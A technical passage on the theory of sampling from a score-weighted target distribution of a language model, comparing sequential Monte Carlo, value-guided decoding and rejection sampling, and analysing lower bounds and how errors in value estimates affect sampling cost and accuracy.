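When V̂ is exact, a single response from value-guided decoding is a perfect sample, but the bound of Golowich and colleagues still contains the term H/√N. This gap is partly due to a real weakness of SMC with the base model as proposal.

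The paper's example uses fair random bits and a target in which every 1 doubles the score, so each bit under the target is 1 with probability 2/3. Suppose SMC runs with two particles and exact values. If one particle draws a 1 and the other a 0, their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the 1 gets two-thirds of the total, as it should. If both draw a 1, each gets half, because rescaling the weights to sum to one removes the effect of both being high. Averaged over all cases, a bit in the output is 1 about 58% of the time instead of 67%.

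More particles reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. For large N, the probability of a 1 is too low by about 0.15/N. This bias affects every bit, so the expected number of 1s in the response is too low by about 0.15·H/N. The number of 1s has a standard deviation of about 0.47·√H, so the bias is hard to detect only if N is large compared with √H. With 10,000 bits and ten particles, the output has on average about 150 too few 1s, which is more than three standard deviations.

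The same calculation shows that the general bound can far exceed the number of particles needed. In the soft three-token problem with exact values and H = 100, about a dozen particles reduce the total variation error to 0.1, while the theorem guarantees that error only with 1.4 million. The theorem has to cover every problem with the same C_act and χ²_h, some of which may be much harder, but nobody has yet shown that any of them needs a number of particles that grows like H². Golowich and colleagues leave the correct dependence on H as an open question.

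They also change the algorithm to remove the interference. SMC with rejection sampling builds each new population as follows:

1. Pick one of the current particles at random, all with equal probability.
2. Draw a next step for it from the base model.
3. Accept the extended prefix with probability V̂(extended prefix) / (η·V̂(prefix)), where η is at least as large as the biggest one-step increase in V̂.
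4. Repeat until the new population has N members.

The program accepts or rejects an extension based only on that extension and its prefix, not on the extensions drawn for other particles. In the example with bits, it accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, which gives the right proportions even with one particle. It still resamples, because it accepts more extensions of a prefix whose continuations look better than V̂ predicted.

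For this algorithm, Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation error is at most

(1/√N) · ( sum over h from 1 to H of √χ²_h )

and that the expected running time is of order N·H·η. The separate H has gone, so the error falls to zero as V̂ becomes exact. If every √χ²_h is at most about 1/H, a constant number of particles is enough at any length.

For the soft three-token rule at H = 100 and an error of at most 0.1, the two theorems guarantee these costs:

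| Estimates | Tokens drawn, standard SMC | Tokens drawn, SMC with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.4×10^8 | 143 |
| Too high or too low by 1% | 1.5×10^8 | 1.4×10^4 |
| Too high or too low by a factor of 2 | 4.3×10^8 | 3.2×10^8 |

The change is very useful when the estimates are good and makes little difference when they are poor.

Another remedy is to accept or reject whole runs. The bias arises because runs count equally, when those with a higher estimate of Z should count for more. Golowich and colleagues show that keeping each run with a probability proportional to its estimate, and otherwise starting again, corrects for this. If V̂ is within a constant factor of V* at every prefix, the number of particles then grows roughly in proportion to H and only logarithmically with 1/δ.

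### When one step carries most of the divergence

All these results depend on C_act or L being moderate, which means that no single step may be too hard. The KL divergence alone doesn't show whether this is so. Suppose a target is 40 nats from the base model over 100 steps, and that at each step it simply rules out some of the base model's options. With exact values, a step that carries k nats takes e^k draws on average:

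| How the 40 nats are spread | Average draws for a response |
|---|---|
| Evenly over 100 steps | 149 |
| 4 nats in each of 10 steps | 636 |
| 20 nats in each of 2 steps | 9.7×10^8 |
| All in one step | 2.4×10^17 |

Whole-response sampling takes about 2.4×10^17 draws in every row, so step-by-step sampling saves almost no draws in the last row. SMC with the base model as proposal has the same difficulty, since at least one of its particles has to include the rare option.

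If the difficult step is a single token, the program can evaluate V̂ for the whole vocabulary, which works even if the base model gives the right token a probability of 10^−17. In the theorem by Golowich and colleagues, this corresponds to changing the proposal. They point out that C_act is close to 1 under the locally optimal proposal when V̂ is accurate. Earlier work on better proposals therefore reduces one of the two quantities in their bound, and work on better twists reduces the other.

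When a step is a sentence or a long block, a program can't list all the options, but it can sometimes divide the block into smaller steps. Finding a particular ten-digit number takes about 10^10 draws if the program draws the whole number at once, but about 100 if it chooses digit by digit with exact values. This requires a V̂ that can accurately score the first few digits before the rest are chosen.

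Step-by-step sampling can even take slightly more draws than sampling whole responses. In the earlier example of proofs by induction (1% correct) and by contradiction (19% correct), suppose the model writes the opening in one step and the rest of the proof in a second. Whole-response sampling takes 1/0.028, or about 36, draws on average. With exact values, step-by-step sampling takes about 6.8 draws to choose the opening. Completing the proof then takes 100 draws after an induction opening and about 5.3 after a contradiction opening, which averages about 36 because the target uses induction 32% of the time. The total is about 43 draws. Here C_act is 100 and C_seq is 36, so the example is an exception to Rohatgi and colleagues' remark that C_act is never larger than C_seq.

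A large C_act does less harm if the target rarely takes the steps that make it large. This matters for language models, which give some tokens extremely small probabilities. When Golowich and colleagues compared one model's output under two different prompts, they found the worst-case ratio extremely large and impractical to compute. They also prove a version of their bound that replaces C_act with any chosen limit. The error then increases by the expected number of steps above the limit in a response from the target. If a step with a ratio above 100 occurs once in every hundred responses, a limit of 100 adds 0.01 to the error.

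## The case that the exponential cost is moved rather than removed

The polynomial bounds count how many tokens a program draws and how often it looks up V̂, but not the work of producing V̂. A sceptic will say that the exponential cost has moved there. Rohatgi and colleagues, whose own results favour step-by-step sampling, concede much of this. They write that evaluating V* is typically intractable, and that the benefits of guided sampling are far from apparent once learning a good verifier is also counted.

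Take a family of problems in which no single step is too hard, but no program can sample from the target in polynomial time using only the base model and the score. Suppose a program could compute in polynomial time a V̂ good enough for SMC. SMC evaluates V̂ only polynomially many times, so combining it with that program would sample from the target in polynomial time, contradicting the assumption that no program can. Computing a good V̂ for such a family must therefore take more than polynomial time. It remains to show that such families exist.

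### A hidden string

If the program doesn't know which single string of H random bits the earlier target accepts, it has to search for it. It can look up the score of any finished string, which is 1 for the accepted string and 0 for the rest, so each failed lookup rules out only one string. For H = 100 there are about 1.3×10^30 candidates, so the search takes about 6×10^29 lookups on average.

With exact values of V*, 100 lookups are enough to find the hidden string. V* is zero for any prefix that departs from the string, so each lookup determines one bit.

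The obvious way to estimate V* is to have the base model complete a prefix many times and average the scores. But even if the first bit is right, a completion succeeds with probability only 2^−99. The estimate will most likely be zero for both choices of the first bit until the program has drawn about 6×10^29 completions. Once a completion succeeds, the program has the whole string and no longer needs the estimate. Resampling doesn't help, because the uninformative prefixes can't be told apart.

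Few real scores are this uninformative. A password check is one example, because a guess with one wrong character fails in the same way as a guess with every character wrong. But a checker can reject a program with a syntax error on line three without seeing the rest. The KL divergence doesn't capture this difference. The hidden string and the three-token target at H = 171 are both about 69 nats from the base model, but the three-token target takes only about 257 draws.

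### Lower bounds for programs without guidance

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study an easier task than sampling, in which the program only has to produce one response that satisfies a rule and that the base model could have written. In one example, the single-string target with a string of H zeros, a perfect checker cuts the average number of token draws in rejection sampling from 2^H·H to 2H. That compares two particular algorithms, though, and a program given the rule could print the zeros directly.

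Their first theorem covers every algorithm. The response must now contain an even number of 1s, and the secret is in the base model. The model writes H−1 fair random bits and then a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. For H = 3 and the secret prefix 10, the model can write 001, 010, 111 and 101, and only 101 satisfies the rule. Printing all zeros no longer works, because the model can't write that string unless the secret prefix is all zeros.

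Querying the model on a short prefix returns a fair coin flip, whatever the secret is. Querying it on a prefix of length H−1 only tests whether that prefix is the secret one. The program therefore has to search among 2^(H−1) prefixes. Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of 2^(H−1) calls on average. A program that tried the prefixes in random order would succeed about halfway through, so the bound should probably be half as large, but the growth is exponential either way.

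A process verifier, which Botta and colleagues define as a checker that reports whether some continuation of a prefix would satisfy the rule, doesn't help in this example. It would accept every unfinished prefix, because there is always a bit that makes the number of 1s even. V* does help, because it averages over what the base model would write and is positive only along the secret prefix. Computing V* can therefore require knowing how the model behaves after very unlikely prefixes. Botta and colleagues think, but don't prove, that this is a plausible obstacle in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on rare text and long strings are more likely to contain it.

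A developer can also inspect a model's weights, which the first theorem doesn't allow for. In the second theorem, nothing is secret. The program is given a list of H whole numbers and a total, and each bit of the response indicates whether the corresponding number is included. A response is acceptable if the included numbers add up to the total. The base model can be a series of fair coin flips, and checking a response takes only addition. But a program that could always produce an acceptable response would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time program can do this for every list.

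Training also faces this kind of limit. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a parallel lower bound, based on sequence-level coverage, for algorithms that explore during training.

These are all worst-case results. They show that no method works quickly on every problem, but a typical request to a language model may not contain a hidden string or a hard knapsack problem.

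### When V̂ stays flat for too long

Zhu and Lu consider a program whose V̂ meets only one condition, that adding a step to a prefix never changes V̂ by more than a factor of L. They prove that some problems then take time of order L^(2H/3).

In their construction, the base model chooses uniformly among L tokens at each step, and a secret prefix covers the first two-thirds of the response. V̂ equals 1 throughout those two-thirds. In the last third, each step multiplies V̂ by L if the response began with the secret prefix and divides it by L if it didn't. The final V̂ is the score. The proof then runs as follows:

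1. Only a fraction L^(−2H/3) of the base model's responses begin with the secret prefix, but each of them scores L^(2H/3) times as much as any other response. These factors cancel, and slightly more than half of the target's probability falls on responses with the secret prefix.
2. A sampler within 1/3 of the target in total variation must therefore produce the secret prefix more than 1/6 of the time.
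3. Suppose the secret prefix is random and the program examines Q prefixes of that length. Until it reaches the right one, every lookup gives the same result wherever the secret is, so it succeeds with probability at most Q/L^(2H/3).
4. Q must therefore be at least L^(2H/3)/6.

For L = 2 and H = 99, that is about 1.2×10^19 prefixes. The construction needs the last third because V̂ can change only by a factor of L per step. Building up a ratio of L^(2H/3) therefore takes H/3 steps, with V̂ growing on one side and shrinking on the other.

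The KL divergence in this example is only about 22 nats, and exp(22.2) is about 4×10^9. Whole-response sampling needs many more draws than that because the log ratio varies so widely. About half of the target looks like the base model, and the other half is concentrated on responses that the base model almost never produces. In this situation, the number of draws needed is about exp(K/ε), which is 1.8×10^19 for ε = 1/2.

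The same target would be easy to sample with exact values. With L = 2, the first token of the secret prefix has about three times the value of the alternative, and value-guided decoding would need at most about two draws per token. The V̂ in the construction fails because its one-step error is a factor of L at every step of the last third. Zhu and Lu's polynomial bound does not cover such estimates because it requires one-step errors of order 1/H. An estimate that met this requirement for the same final score would have to assign higher value to the secret prefix long before the last third. No general method can compute such an estimate efficiently from the flat one, by the argument at the start of this section.

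### Values as counts

V* of a prefix is the constant Z of a smaller sampling problem, in which the prefix is fixed and only the remaining tokens are random. If the base model chooses uniformly among B options at each step and the score is yes/no, then

V*(prefix of length h) = (number of acceptable completions) / B^(H−h)

Computing V* is then a counting problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe value functions as generalising counting oracles, hypothetical subroutines that return the number of solutions and that theorists use to study sampling.

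Three selections from the numbers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 11: 3 + 8, 5 + 6, and 2 + 3 + 6. Only the last includes the 2, so including it has value 1/16 and leaving it out has value 2/16. A sampler for the target should therefore include the 2 one time in three.

A checker that only reports whether a solution still exists would accept both choices, so the program would include the 2 half the time. Botta and colleagues prove that token-by-token rejection with a perfect yes/no checker can miss the target distribution for this reason. Knowing whether a prefix can succeed may be enough to find one response, but sampling also requires knowing how often each prefix succeeds.

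Counting is sometimes easy even when there are exponentially many responses. In the knapsack problem, the number of completions depends only on which numbers are left and how much of the total remains, so a program can work backwards from the last number and fill in a table with one entry for each combination. For 100 numbers below 1,000, the table has at most about ten million entries and gives the exact V* for all 2^100 full selections and their prefixes. If the numbers have 30 digits, the table is far too large. Botta and colleagues note that the problem is only "weakly" NP-hard, meaning that its difficulty depends on such large numbers.

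The table works because a huge number of prefixes share the same value. The equivalent for a language model would be a short summary of the text so far that determines how likely the base model is to succeed from there. For the three-token rule, that summary is whether a c has appeared and how many tokens remain. There may be no such summary for a half-finished proof.

### From samples back to counts

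For a large class of problems, even a clever sampler can't avoid counting, because its samples could be used to solve the counting problem.

The class consists of self-reducible problems, in which fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. In the example above, deciding whether to include the 2 leaves a knapsack problem with four numbers and possibly a smaller total. Generating text has the same form if the sampler has to work from any prefix. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) proved that, for self-reducible problems, approximate counting is possible in polynomial time if and only if approximate sampling is. The lecture notes *Approx. Counting ⇐⇒ Approx. Sampling* add that an exact counter gives an exact sampler.

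Going from counts to samples is value-guided decoding. To go from samples to counts, a program can estimate Z as follows:

1. Draw responses from the target and pick a common first token.
2. Draw a fresh batch and record the share of responses that begin with this token.
3. Fix the token and repeat both steps for the next position, now sampling from the target restricted to responses with the fixed prefix.
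4. After the last position, multiply the shares. The product estimates π*(y) for the response y that the fixed tokens spell out.
5. Calculate Z = π_ref(y)·τ(y) / π*(y).

In the three-token problem at H = 100, each share is about 1/2, so π*(y) is about (1/2)^100. The base model gives y probability (1/3)^100, and dividing that by π*(y) gives Z = (2/3)^100, or about 2.5×10^−18. Estimating each share from a fresh batch of 10,000 responses, about a million in all, would typically put the estimate of Z within 10% of the true value. If we instead estimated Z by drawing whole responses from the base model, we would need about 4×10^17 draws to see one success.

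Starting the same procedure from a longer prefix gives an estimate of V* at that prefix. Any fast sampler can therefore be used to approximate V* quickly. If approximating V* is intractable for some self-reducible family of problems, then no proposal or resampling scheme can sample from those targets in polynomial time.

This supports the sceptic's claim that good guidance can be as hard to obtain as the samples. But the equivalence also implies that if V* can be approximated in polynomial time, guidance reduces the total computation, even counting the work of estimating V*. The two problems are equally hard only up to polynomial factors, which can be large in practice. The theorem also concerns procedures that handle a whole family of problems, so it doesn't establish how the computation divides between training V̂ once and using it many times.

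### Approximate values can be much cheaper

The samplers don't need exact values of V*, so the intractability of computing it exactly doesn't settle the question. The average-case bound of Golowich and colleagues stays polynomial when V̂ is off by a constant factor, and Rohatgi and colleagues point out that approximating V* can be tractable where computing it exactly is not.

A standard example is the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph, which are the ways to pair every item in one group with an item in another using only permitted pairs. Counting them exactly is #P-complete, so theorists don't expect a polynomial-time method. Yet *Compression of Samplable Sources* lists these matchings among the structures with known sampling algorithms, so by the equivalence they can also be counted approximately. Errors can build up when a sampler uses approximate counts to choose one step at a time.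 Sinclair and Jerrum (1989) solved this problem with a random walk that sometimes steps backwards.

Some problems remain hard even when V* only has to be approximated. In the knapsack construction, a V̂ within any finite factor of V* must be positive for the empty prefix exactly when a solution exists, so computing it is NP-hard even if it can be off by a factor of a million. The average-case condition is looser, since it allows V̂ to be positive at some prefixes that cannot lead to a solution. But the base model flips fair coins, so C_act is at most 2, and SMC with such a V̂ would find a solution in polynomial time with high probability. Computing a V̂ that meets the looser condition must therefore be about as hard.

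An estimate can also have a small average error and still be useless for sampling. For the hidden string, a V̂ of zero at every unfinished prefix has an average absolute error of 2^−100 over prefixes from the base model, but a sampler guided by it would never reach the string. Rohatgi and colleagues prove more generally that no efficient algorithm can sample well if it is guaranteed only small additive errors, or only multiplicative errors that are small on average over the base model's responses. The errors have to be small on prefixes that are common under the target, and the base model may almost never write those prefixes.

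No one has yet proved which language-model targets resemble matchings and which resemble hidden strings. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training methods can produce values accurate enough for their guarantees to hold.

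## How accurate the intermediate estimates must be

How accurate the estimates must be depends on whether the sampler can correct its earlier choices. Value-guided decoding builds one response and never revises it, so small errors in V̂ can add up over a long response. SMC can correct for some of these errors by resampling, but it also fails when the errors grow along the response.

### A small error repeated at every token

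Rohatgi and colleagues slightly change the three-token example, in which the target forbids the token c. Their V̂ is exact unless the prefix ends in a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. Under the target, a and b are equally likely at every step. Value-guided decoding instead draws a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is about 0.52 for ε = 0.1 and 0.6 for ε = 0.5.

A response from the target contains H/2 a's on average, with a standard deviation of √H/2. For small ε, value-guided decoding adds about εH/4 extra a's. The surplus grows in proportion to H while the natural variation grows only like √H, so the bias becomes easier to detect as the response gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at least of order ε√H, until it levels off near its maximum of 1. A normal approximation gives these distances:

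| Error ε | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

A program could try to correct the bias by generating many complete responses with value-guided decoding and reweighting them. For ε = 0.5, each a multiplies a response's weight by 0.5/0.6 = 5/6, and each b multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 5/4. The KL divergence of the target from the guided output is 0.0204 nats per token, compared with 0.405 without guidance, so this flawed V̂ removes about 95% of the divergence. The remaining divergence still grows in proportion to H. It is 20.4 nats at H = 1,000, which requires about 7×10^8 responses, and 40.8 nats at H = 2,000, which requires about 5×10^17.

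SMC applies the same factors one token at a time. With the locally optimal proposal, a particle whose last token is *a* gets weight 5/6 at the next step, and one whose last token is *b* gets 5/4. The proposal draws token *a* 60% of the time, and 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so resampling corrects the balance on average one token later.

The main SMC bound of Golowich and colleagues covers this V̂, with the base model as proposal. Here C_act is 1.5, and every χ²_h is 1.25 × 5/6 − 1, or about 0.042. For an error of at most 0.1, the bound gives these particle counts:

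| Horizon H | Complete responses to reweight | Particles in the SMC bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7×10^8 | 2×10^8 |
| 2,000 | 5×10^17 | 9×10^8 |

The two methods have similar counts at H = 1,000, but doubling the length to 2,000 multiplies one count by four and the other by several hundred million.

The particle counts in the table are sufficient but far higher than necessary in this example. Suppose the program uses the locally optimal proposal and resamples just before it draws each token, which it can do because the weight doesn't depend on the new token. A direct calculation shows that the probability of an *a* in the output then exceeds one half by about 0.1/N. Reducing the total variation error to 0.1 therefore takes about 26 particles at H = 1,000 and about 37 at H = 2,000.

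### Guidance that arrives late

V̂ can also fail by lagging one bit behind. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes fair random bits and every 1 multiplies the score by e, so each bit is 1 about 73% of the time under the target. V̂ at any prefix equals the exact value of that prefix without its last bit.

This V̂ is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But it gives the same value to both candidates for the next bit, so value-guided decoding samples from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the effect with the usual fine-tuning objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. They set the reward to the share of 1s and β to 1/H. The target then scores about 0.62 at every length, while both the base model and value-guided decoding score 0.50.

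V̂ still reflects each bit, but one step later. SMC can then copy the particles that drew a 1 and drop some of those that drew a 0. In the SMC bound, C_act is about 1.46 and χ²_h is about 0.21. At H = 1,000, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with about 3×10^8 particles. Reweighting complete responses would take around 10^48 of them.

The number of particles in the bound grows exponentially with the delay in V̂, but for a fixed delay it still grows only polynomially with H. If V̂ lags by d bits, 1 + χ²_h becomes about 1.21^d. Compared with exact values, the number of particles in the bound rises by a factor of about 12 for a delay of 10 bits and about 16,000 for a delay of 50. In effect, SMC samples each stretch of d bits without guidance, because V̂ does not yet reflect how well the particles did on it. If the delay is as long as the response, V̂ is constant until the last token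 and SMC is no better than whole-response sampling.

Some delay is plausible for language models, because a value model may be able to evaluate only the finished lines of a proof. Sampling whole lines as blocks avoids the delay, but longer blocks usually require more samples.

### How SMC loses the good prefixes

In the delayed example, V̂ is uninformative for a while. A misleading V̂ can do more damage, because it can cause SMC to drop every copy of a good prefix before the true score is available.

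Suppose the first token of a proof determines whether it uses induction or contradiction, the base model chooses each half the time, and every proof scores 1. The target is then the base model, so one ordinary response from it is an exact sample. Suppose also that V̂ is accurate for induction proofs but too low for contradiction proofs. Its error grows by 10% per step for the first 100 of 200 steps, then shrinks by 10% per step until V̂ is correct again at the end.

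An SMC run with 1,000 particles starts with about 500 proofs by induction and 500 by contradiction. After 72 steps, V̂ undervalues contradiction by a factor of about 1,000, and the population contains an average of about one proof by contradiction. By the midpoint, V̂ is off by a factor of about 13,800, and the average has fallen to 0.07. The error in V̂ then shrinks, but resampling can only copy particles that still exist. Nearly every run ends with induction proofs alone, and the output is off by almost 0.5 in total variation, which is worse than using no guidance.

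If V̂ doesn't recover before the end, the true score replaces it at the last token and gives any surviving contradiction proof about 1.7×10^8 times as much weight as an induction proof. In the rare run where one survives, that particle takes nearly all the weight, so the weights degenerate again. To have a good chance of keeping one contradiction proof to the end, the program would need about 10^8 particles for 200 steps and about 10^16 for 400. SMC therefore still needs exponentially many particles, though the problem doesn't appear until the last reweighting.

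The effective sample size can't be used to detect this problem, because it depends only on the surviving particles. The problem does show up in χ²_h, which is about 3,400 at step 100 in the version where V̂ recovers, but computing χ²_h requires knowing the exact values or having samples from the target.

### What one-step errors do to a single response

The misleading V̂ that recovers by the end never changes by more than 10% from one step to the next, so its average one step later is within 10% of its current value. Its one-step error is therefore at most 10%, even though its global error reaches a factor of 13,800. Zhu and Lu base their analysis on the one-step error, and from here on ε again stands for their limit on it.

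Their proof that value-guided decoding is within 2Hε of the target follows the error through one step at a time:

1. Take the intermediate target for prefixes of length h, which weights each prefix by V̂. Compare it with a second distribution that weights each prefix by the average of V̂ one step later.
2. These two sets of weights differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε, so the distributions are at most 2ε apart (for ε up to one half).
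3. Extending a prefix from the second distribution by the rule of value-guided decoding gives exactly the intermediate target for length h + 1.
4. Applying the same rule to two distributions can't move them further apart. Each step therefore adds at most 2ε to the distance between the program's output and the intermediate target.

The error can grow in proportion to H. Suppose V̂ gives induction and contradiction the same value after the first token, then rises by a factor of 1 + ε per step for induction and falls by the same factor for contradiction, ending at the true scores. Value-guided decoding picks each opening half the time. For ε = 0.001, the target probability of induction is 54.9% at H = 100 and 59.8% at H = 200, so the error roughly doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, while the bound doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

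In the perturbed three-token example, the error grows only like √H because some one-step factors raise a sequence's probability and others lower it, so they partly cancel. A V̂ that is 1% too high after each a has a one-step error of about 0.5%. At H = 1,000, the actual error is 0.06, while the bound 2Hε is 10, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Zhu and Lu interpret their result as showing that value-guided decoding gets closer to the target only when the one-step error is below 1/(2H). That doesn't follow from an upper bound, and this example contradicts it. Their guarantee is informative only below 1/(2H), but the method can still work above that threshold.

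### Why constant one-step errors can force an exponential search

Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound that applies to every sampler, including SMC. If the only guarantees on V̂ are that its one-step error is at most ε and that it never changes by more than a fixed factor per step, some problems take time of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3).

They reuse their construction with a secret prefix, but V̂ stays constant for the first two-thirds of the response and then rises or falls by a factor of 1 + ε per step instead of L. The number of possible secrets must therefore shrink to (1 + ε)^(2H/3) so that responses with the secret prefix still make up about half of the target.

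The proof assumes 1 + ε equally likely options per step, which isn't possible when ε is a small fraction. One way to repair the proof is to have the base model make a random binary choice only every few steps and keep the other steps deterministic. For ε = 0.1, one choice about every seven steps gives roughly the right number of prefixes.

With ε = 0.1 and H = 300, there are about 1.9×10^8 possible secrets. A sampler within 1/3 of the target in total variation must examine at least a sixth of them, or about 3×10^7. At H = 600, the minimum is about 6×10^15. If the one-step error ε shrinks like 1/H, the number of possible secrets, (1 + ε)^(2H/3), never exceeds e^(2/3), or about 1.9, and the lower bound no longer grows. This is why Zhu and Lu ask for one-step errors of order 1/H, which is around 0.1% at every prefix for a response of 1,000 steps.

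### How this fits with polynomial cost under constant global error

This result and the bound of Golowich and colleagues are compatible because they restrict V̂ in different ways. They appear to conflict because Golowich and colleagues' bound on the cost stays polynomial when V̂ is off by a constant factor at every prefix, and such a V̂ can have one-step errors that don't shrink as H grows.

The link between the two kinds of error is an identity that follows from the definition of value-guided decoding. For any prefix where V̂ isn't zero,

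V*(prefix) / V̂(prefix) = average of the product, over the remaining steps, of (average of V̂ one step later) / V̂

The outer average is over completions of the prefix sampled by value-guided decoding, and the true score again replaces V̂ at the last step. Each factor in the product is a one-step error, so the global error is the product of the one-step errors along each completion, averaged over completions.

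If the one-step errors are all in the same direction, they compound. In the secret-prefix problem with ε = 0.1 and H = 300, if a response begins with the secret prefix, each step in the last third multiplies V̂ by 1.1. When the last third begins, the exact value of that prefix is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, but V̂ is still 1. For every other prefix of that length, V̂ is too high by the same factor. The global error exceeds any constant limit when H is large enough, so the polynomial bound doesn't apply to this V̂.

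One-step errors don't compound if they average out. In the perturbed three-token example with V̂ 50% too high after each a, the factor is 5/6 after an a and 5/4 after a b. Value-guided decoding draws a and b with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the average factor is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 5/4 = 1. Extra steps in the middle leave this average unchanged, and the global error stays at a factor of 1.5 however long the response is. Within a single response the factors still multiply, so value-guided decoding drifts, but SMC does not because it averages over particles.

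Suppose V̂ is within a factor of C of V* everywhere. V* at a prefix equals the average of V* one step later, so V̂ at a prefix can differ from the average of V̂ one step later by a factor of up to C². This can happen at every step while V̂ stays within a factor of C of V*.

A small one-step error therefore limits the global error only if it remains small after compounding. Zhu and Lu say that a sampler can avoid exponential time only when one-step errors are small. This is true of guarantees based on the one-step error alone, but a sampler can still avoid exponential time with some V̂ whose one-step error is large. In the perturbed example, where the one-step error is 25%, SMC with the locally optimal proposal needs about 26 particles at H = 1,000, but Zhu and Lu's formula gives about 10^588 (leaving aside the prefixes containing c, where V̂ is zero and their assumptions fail).

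The one-step error is easier to measure than the global error. A program can measure it at a given prefix by comparing V̂ there with the average of V̂ over the possible next tokens. Measuring the global error requires estimating V*, which may take an enormous number of completions if success is rare. But the theorem of Zhu and Lu requires the one-step error to be small at every prefix, and measuring it at a sample of prefixes can't establish that.

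### Rare but extreme errors

The main SMC bound tolerates large errors at a few prefixes, but extreme errors at even a tiny fraction of prefixes can make χ²_h enormous.

Suppose that at each length V̂ is too low by a factor of 10^12 for one in 100,000 prefixes under the target, and exact for the rest. Then χ²_h is about 10^7. For C_act = 1.5, H = 1,000 and an error of at most 0.1, the main bound requires about 1.5×10^15 particles. This seems excessive, since losing all the undervalued prefixes would remove very little of the target's probability mass.

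Golowich and colleagues prove a second bound that treats such prefixes as lost. Choose a limit M of at least 1, and call a prefix underrepresented if its probability under the target is at least M times its probability under the intermediate target. The total variation error of SMC with N particles is then at most

H·√(M·C_act/N) + sum over h from 1 to H−1 of P(underrepresented prefix at length h)

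where the probabilities refer to the target. The proof splits each random change in the estimate of Z into an ordinary part and a part due to very large ratios. Sampling noise in the ordinary part shrinks as N grows. The part due to large ratios contributes at most the probability of meeting one.

With M = 2, the sum in the example is about 0.01. The bound then requires about 3.7×10^8 particles for a total error of 0.1, which is within a factor of three of what the main bound requires with exact values. It no longer depends on how far V̂ undervalues the rare prefixes. For a fixed M, however, adding particles can't lower the guaranteed error below about 0.01.

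The sum also has more terms as H grows. Keeping it below δ requires the share of underrepresented prefixes at each length to be below about δ/H, which is one in 10,000 for H = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. This can be too strict, because the sum may count the same loss many times. For example, if V̂ undervalues prefixes with one rare opening at every length, the sum counts that loss at all 999 lengths, even though those outputs are lost only once.

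The second bound does not tolerate extreme overestimates, even rare ones. If V̂ is 10^12 times too high for one in 100,000 prefixes, those prefixes get about 10^7 times as much weight in the intermediate target as all the others together. The others are then underrepresented by a factor of 10^7, even though they make up nearly all of the true target. Undervaluing a prefix mainly reduces its own share of the particles, but overvaluing one leaves fewer particles for all the others. For a value model that guides SMC, overrating a rare kind of mistake can therefore be much worse than overlooking a rare kind of good answer.

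### Error measures that don't suffice

Estimates with small additive error, or with small multiplicative error on average over the base model's responses, don't guarantee good sampling in general. Additive accuracy can be enough when success is common. If the base model succeeds at least one time in ten from every viable prefix, an additive error of 0.01 in the estimated success probability is a relative error of at most 10%. But additive accuracy is useless on the problems where whole-response sampling needs the most samples, because the success probabilities there are tiny.

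Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small mean squared error in the logarithm of V̂ (scaled by β when the score is an exponentiated reward) isn't enough either. Squaring a logarithm penalises extreme errors too little, even though the logarithm seems suited to a problem about ratios because it treats a factor of two the same way at every scale. In the earlier example, V̂ is 10^12 times too high for one in 100,000 prefixes. The logarithm of 10^12 is 27.6, and its square is about 763, so the mean squared error over prefixes from the target is only 0.008, or a typical error of about 9%. Yet SMC would place only about one particle in ten million on the ordinary prefixes, which make up nearly all of the target.

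Rohatgi and colleagues instead limit the averages of V̂/V* and V*/V̂ over prefixes from the target, the same two averages that determine χ²_h. The average of V̂/V* is about 10^7 in this case, so these averages do detect it. Common training methods don't control these averages directly. They minimise the squared error between V̂ and the final scores of the base model's own responses, so the resulting accuracy is additive and averaged over the base model.

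### Value functions that are consistent by construction

In the perturbed and delayed examples, V̂ at a prefix doesn't equal the average of V̂ one step later. Rohatgi and colleagues show that value-guided decoding doesn't amplify errors if V̂ is consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some score, even the wrong one.

A consistent V̂ has no one-step errors, so value-guided decoding samples exactly from the wrong score's target, and the only error is the distance between that target and the true one. If the two scores differ by at most 10% on every response, a lemma by Zhu and Lu bounds this distance at about 0.11 in total variation, at any length. A V̂ that is 10% too high after every a is just as accurate at each prefix, but value-guided decoding with it has a total variation error of 0.55 at H = 1,000 and 0.98 at H = 10,000.

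Consistency rules out the second kind of V̂. If an exact value function favoured a at every step, its underlying score would have to reward every a, and the gap between that score and the true score would grow with the number of a's.

One way to guarantee consistency is to define V̂ through a second language model:

V̂(prefix) = (second model's probability of the prefix) / (base model's probability of the prefix)

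Averaging this ratio over the base model's next tokens gives the ratio for the current prefix, because the second model's next-token probabilities sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this property explains why implicitly defined value functions like this one seem to guide individual tokens better than those trained by regression. They add that implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

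With this V̂, value-guided decoding samples from the second model, so all the difficulty lies in training that model to match the target. The 10% condition is very hard to meet for a long response because it limits the ratio for the whole response, and small errors at each token can multiply to a factor exponential in its length.

SMC can't easily repair such errors. For example, V̂ could be the exact value function for a score that forbids c and multiplies by 1.5 for every a. Value-guided decoding with this consistent V̂ draws a 60% of the time, as it does with the perturbed V̂ at ε = 0.5, so the two can't be told apart from their output. With the perturbed V̂, each surplus a affects the weights one token later, and 26 particles are enough at H = 1,000. With the consistent V̂ and the locally optimal proposal, every weight stays at 1 until the true score is applied at the last token, and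 SMC needs about 7×10^8 particles.

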